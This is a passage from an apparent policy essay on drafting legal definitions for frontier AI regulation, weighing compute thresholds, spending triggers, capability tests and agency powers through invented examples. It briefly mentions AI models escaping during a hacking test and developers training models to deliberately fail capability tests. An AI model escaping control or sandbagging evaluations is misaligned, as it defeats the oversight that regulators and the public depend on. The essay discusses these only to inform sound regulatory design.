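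A legislature can more directly make itself revisit a law by writing "This Act expires on January 1, 2030." Congress put an expiry date on Section 702, the 2008 law under which agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies. The date has made Congress revisit the law every few years, but in April 2026 Congress failed to agree on terms, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Time to Make a Deal*. Some members wanted to require warrants for searches of Americans' data, and the Trump administration wanted a renewal without reforms. The surveillance can also continue past the deadline. A court approves it annually, and the approvals in force when the law expires stay valid until they run out, in about March 2027, according to the foundation's *A Bad Few Weeks for Mass Surveillance*. An expiry date in an AI law would have a further weakness, since companies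 that dislike the law would only have to block its renewal.

Dickinson (2026) thinks legislators should mostly leave new technology alone, because statutes written for it are brittle and protect established firms. Dickinson argues that the common law, the general rules judges have developed, can already deal with new technology. Judges can extend an old principle without waiting for a legislature, but they usually act after somebody has been hurt and has sued, so California would not have learned of the July escape through the common law.

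Better wording also cannot repair every law that has stopped working. *A First Approach to Legal Obsolescence in an Age of Technological Change* (Salvador, 2026), a review of 62 works, distinguishes laws that people have stopped obeying from laws that no longer achieve their purpose when people do obey them. In one American case, Secret Service agents read and deleted emails on a computer they had seized. The court held that they had not broken the wiretapping laws, which protected messages in transit but not in storage. A broader definition would have protected the stored emails. Copyright law already covered online copying, so a broader definition would have done little to help when the law became much harder to enforce.

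### Functions, data and customers

The invented mining law from the start shows how the simplest repairs work. It defined assaying as receiving a sample of ore and reporting its metals, so it missed the analyst who received readings by email. The ministry could define the function instead:

> To assay is to report which metals an ore contains.

This covers the analyst, but also a journalist who repeats the result and a teacher who explains it. Functional definitions tend to cover people who do only a small or harmless part of the work. Adding "as a business" and "from the person's own analysis" would exclude most of them, but an inspector would have to judge each person's contribution rather than look for a furnace.

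The ministry could also list the data beside the thing:

> To assay is to receive a sample of ore, or data taken from one, and report which metals it contains.

CLIAC's proposal for laboratories and New York's law on gun files both work this way. A common problem is that the old duties do not suit the people newly covered. If licensed assayers must keep every sample for five years, an analyst who works only with data has no samples to keep. Crootof and Ard give a graver example in *Structuring Techlaw*. Naval treaties of the 1930s applied the rules for surface warships to submarines, requiring them to bring a merchant ship's crew and passengers to safety before sinking it. Submarines had no room for these people, and navies widely ignored the rule in the Second World War. A list also goes out of date when the work moves to something not on it. For example, a law that names chips and weights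 does not cover a company that copies a model's abilities from its answers.

A third repair follows the customer:

> Whoever reports on the metals in ore for a customer in the province must hold a licence.

A law can apply based on where the customer is, as Britain's does for gambling and American states' do for sales tax. Export officials instead look at where a company or its parent has its headquarters. Both tests still work when the analyst moves abroad, but they depend on facts that people can hide or change, and on some power over a firm that has no office in the country.

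### Regulating the company

An AI law can also cover a company because of its size or spending, and regulate everything risky it does. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the fullest case for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The research must aim at models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, so a bank's spending on fraud-detection software would not count.

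They argue that some of the worst risks do not belong to any single model. A foreign government might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage a safety system. A developer might also have one model that works well by itself but knows nothing dangerous about biology, and a weaker one that has that knowledge. Neither may be very dangerous alone, but together they could be, and checking each model separately under the law would not reveal that risk.

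A company trigger also removes the need to decide when a changed model counts as a new one. The law can require a covered developer to report regularly any major new ability or dangerous tendency in whatever it is training, storing or using. This duty would have applied to OpenAI's prototype in July, even though OpenAI never meant to release it.

A company could try to divide its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking, labor and bankruptcy law already have ways of treating related firms as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that a sham division would be obvious. Their reply seems right for a laboratory spending billions.

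The harder objection is that a small firm may build a dangerous model. Suppose a leading model takes $500 million of compute to train. If training became six times more efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, matching that model two years later would cost about $14 million, even if chips got no cheaper. At a threefold yearly gain, it would cost about $56 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their rule would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread this way, and say they "do not have any very good answer" for models behind the frontier. They argue that the largest developers would still pose risks of their own. This is a good reason to have a company rule, but not to rely on one alone.

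Two recent state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, use company size only as a second condition, adding a revenue test to a compute threshold. A spending test like Ball and Ramakrishnan's would also cover a heavily funded laboratory that earns little. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes Illinois's framework as similar to California's and treats the choice of companies to cover as still open. A 2026 proposal in Lawfare would make every frontier developer obey an industry body whose rules have the force of law, but it would still require a definition of "frontier developer." The executive branch is considering such a body.

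### Testing what a model can do

If a legislature worries about models that can hack, it could write:

> A covered model is one that can break into a well-defended network without human help.

Defining models by what they can do targets the danger directly, so better algorithms and distillation don't weaken the definition. But someone has to test the model, and the result depends on how they do it. Suppose a test has fifty hacking tasks, the law covers any model that solves at least half, and a particular model has a one-in-ten chance of solving each task on any attempt. If the tester allows one attempt per task, the model will solve about five. If the tester allows ten, its chance of solving a given task is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, and it will solve about 33. The law would therefore cover the model under the second test but not the first. The time allowed also matters, because many models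 do better when they can use more computation on each answer.

Developers can game a test by training a model to refuse or fail the tasks, or they can avoid testing altogether. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a law triggered by dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to look for them, at a time when the public relies on developers for most of what it knows about these risks.

Tests may also come too late. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect dangerous abilities to appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. OpenAI's models escaped during a hacking test, so a duty triggered by the test result would have begun after the break-in. Testing at intervals during training would help, but the law would first need another trigger to determine who must do it.

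The EU's AI Act already has an ability test as well as a compute threshold. It presumes that a model above the threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That standard rises as new models improve, so an older model can stop meeting it while remaining as dangerous as before. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on the abilities relevant to each risk and keep it current.

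In California, Anthropic has proposed using test results at a later stage. In an October 2026 letter to Governor Newsom, it proposed that independent evaluators report risks to the state's attorney general, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*. If the attorney general saw a near-term risk of catastrophic harm, a court could halt the model's release, its internal use or further work on it. OpenAI's recommendations did not include such court orders. Anthropic's draft federal bill would give the Commerce Department a similar role. Using tests this way avoids much of the problem with late results, because the evaluators are already at work when the dangerous ability appears.

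### Letting an agency change the number

A statute can set a threshold and add a sentence such as this:

> The agency may change this figure as training methods and chips improve.

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission this power and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to use it. The European Parliament and the member states have three months to object to a delegated act and can extend this to six. The Commission has had the power since August 2024 but has so far preferred guidelines, such as the one-third rule for modified models. Guidelines are quicker to write but do not bind courts.

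California left the power to change SB 53's definitions with its legislature, and the first yearly review of them is due by January 1, 2027. Neither the EU nor California has yet changed its compute threshold. BIS, which can rewrite its own rules, replaced its technical test for chips after one year, but by then Nvidia's redesigned chips had made the flaw obvious. By contrast, no single event would show the Commission that its 10^25 threshold has become wrong.

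American courts allow this kind of delegation if the statute is explicit. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has asked whether Congress gave the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and it has not struck down a statute for lacking one since 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) it upheld, 6–3, a telephone subsidy program whose budget Congress had left to an agency. A power to adjust a threshold "so that it continues to cover the most capable models" would very likely pass this test.

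The *major questions* doctrine, which the Institute for Law & AI discusses in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, is a greater risk. It requires clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides something of vast economic or political importance. A power to change the number of operations clearly lets the agency set a new number, but does not clearly let it replace operations with pretraining loss or extend the law to every business that uses a model. If Congress wants the agency to have those options, it should list them. In 2007, Bennett Moses could assume that judges would defer to an agency on ambiguous words. *Loper Bright* ended that deference, but Congress can still expressly give an agency the power to define a term. Under the test California's courts use, the legislature must settle the basic policy and give the agency standards, so the state could probably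 have let its department change the figure.

### One definition, revised twice

Suppose a legislature wants safety plans and incident reports from anyone who develops a model that can break into well-defended networks by itself. Its first draft relies on compute:

> A covered developer is anyone who has trained an AI model using more than 10^26 operations.

Five invented developers show how well this works:

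- A large laboratory spends $4 billion a year on AI. Its methods are efficient, and its best model took 6 × 10^25 operations. The model can break into networks.
- A weather agency used 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train a model that only forecasts the weather.
- A start-up that spends $40 million a year distilled the laboratory's model with 10^25 operations. The copy can also break into networks.
- A trading firm spends $2 billion a year on general-purpose AI and used 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model for its own staff. It can break into networks.
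- A retailer spends $1.2 billion a year on general-purpose assistants for shoppers. None took more than 2 × 10^25 operations, and none can break into anything.

The first draft covers only the trading firm and the weather agency, so it is right about one of the three dangerous developers. The legislature tries a company trigger instead:

> A covered developer is anyone who, together with affiliates, spent more than $1 billion last year on developing general-purpose AI models.

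This brings in the laboratory and drops the weather agency, but it also brings in the retailer and still misses the start-up.

The legislature could add a second trigger. If it joins the two with "and", as SB 53 joins compute and revenue for its heavier duties, a developer escapes whenever either one misses it. If it joins them with "or", the law covers everyone whom either trigger wrongly includes. Since the second draft's worst error is a miss, the legislature chooses "or" and adds an exception to limit the extra coverage:

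> A covered developer is anyone who
> (a) together with affiliates, spent more than $1 billion last year on developing general-purpose AI models, unless approved testers have found that none of its models has a listed ability; or
> (b) has developed or modified a model that approved testers have found to have a listed ability.

An agency approves the testers and keeps the list, which for now contains only the ability to break into well-defended networks.

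| Developer | Dangerous model? | Compute only | Spending only | Spending or tested ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory | Yes | Missed | Covered | Covered |
| Weather agency | No | Wrongly covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Start-up | Yes | Missed | Missed | Covered once someone tests the model |
| Trading firm | Yes | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Retailer | No | Not covered | Wrongly covered | Wrongly covered until its models pass |

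The third draft is weakest in how it covers the start-up, which has no duty to let anyone test its model. The agency can buy an account and run the tests itself if the start-up sells access, but it may never learn that the model exists if the start-up keeps it private.

The exception in (a) is also risky, because the laboratory could train its model to fail the test and so escape the law. The legislature could let test results exempt companies above $1 billion from the safety plan, but not from the duty to report incidents. The retailer would then have to report any break-in, but that is a small burden to accept so that the laboratory must still report its incidents.
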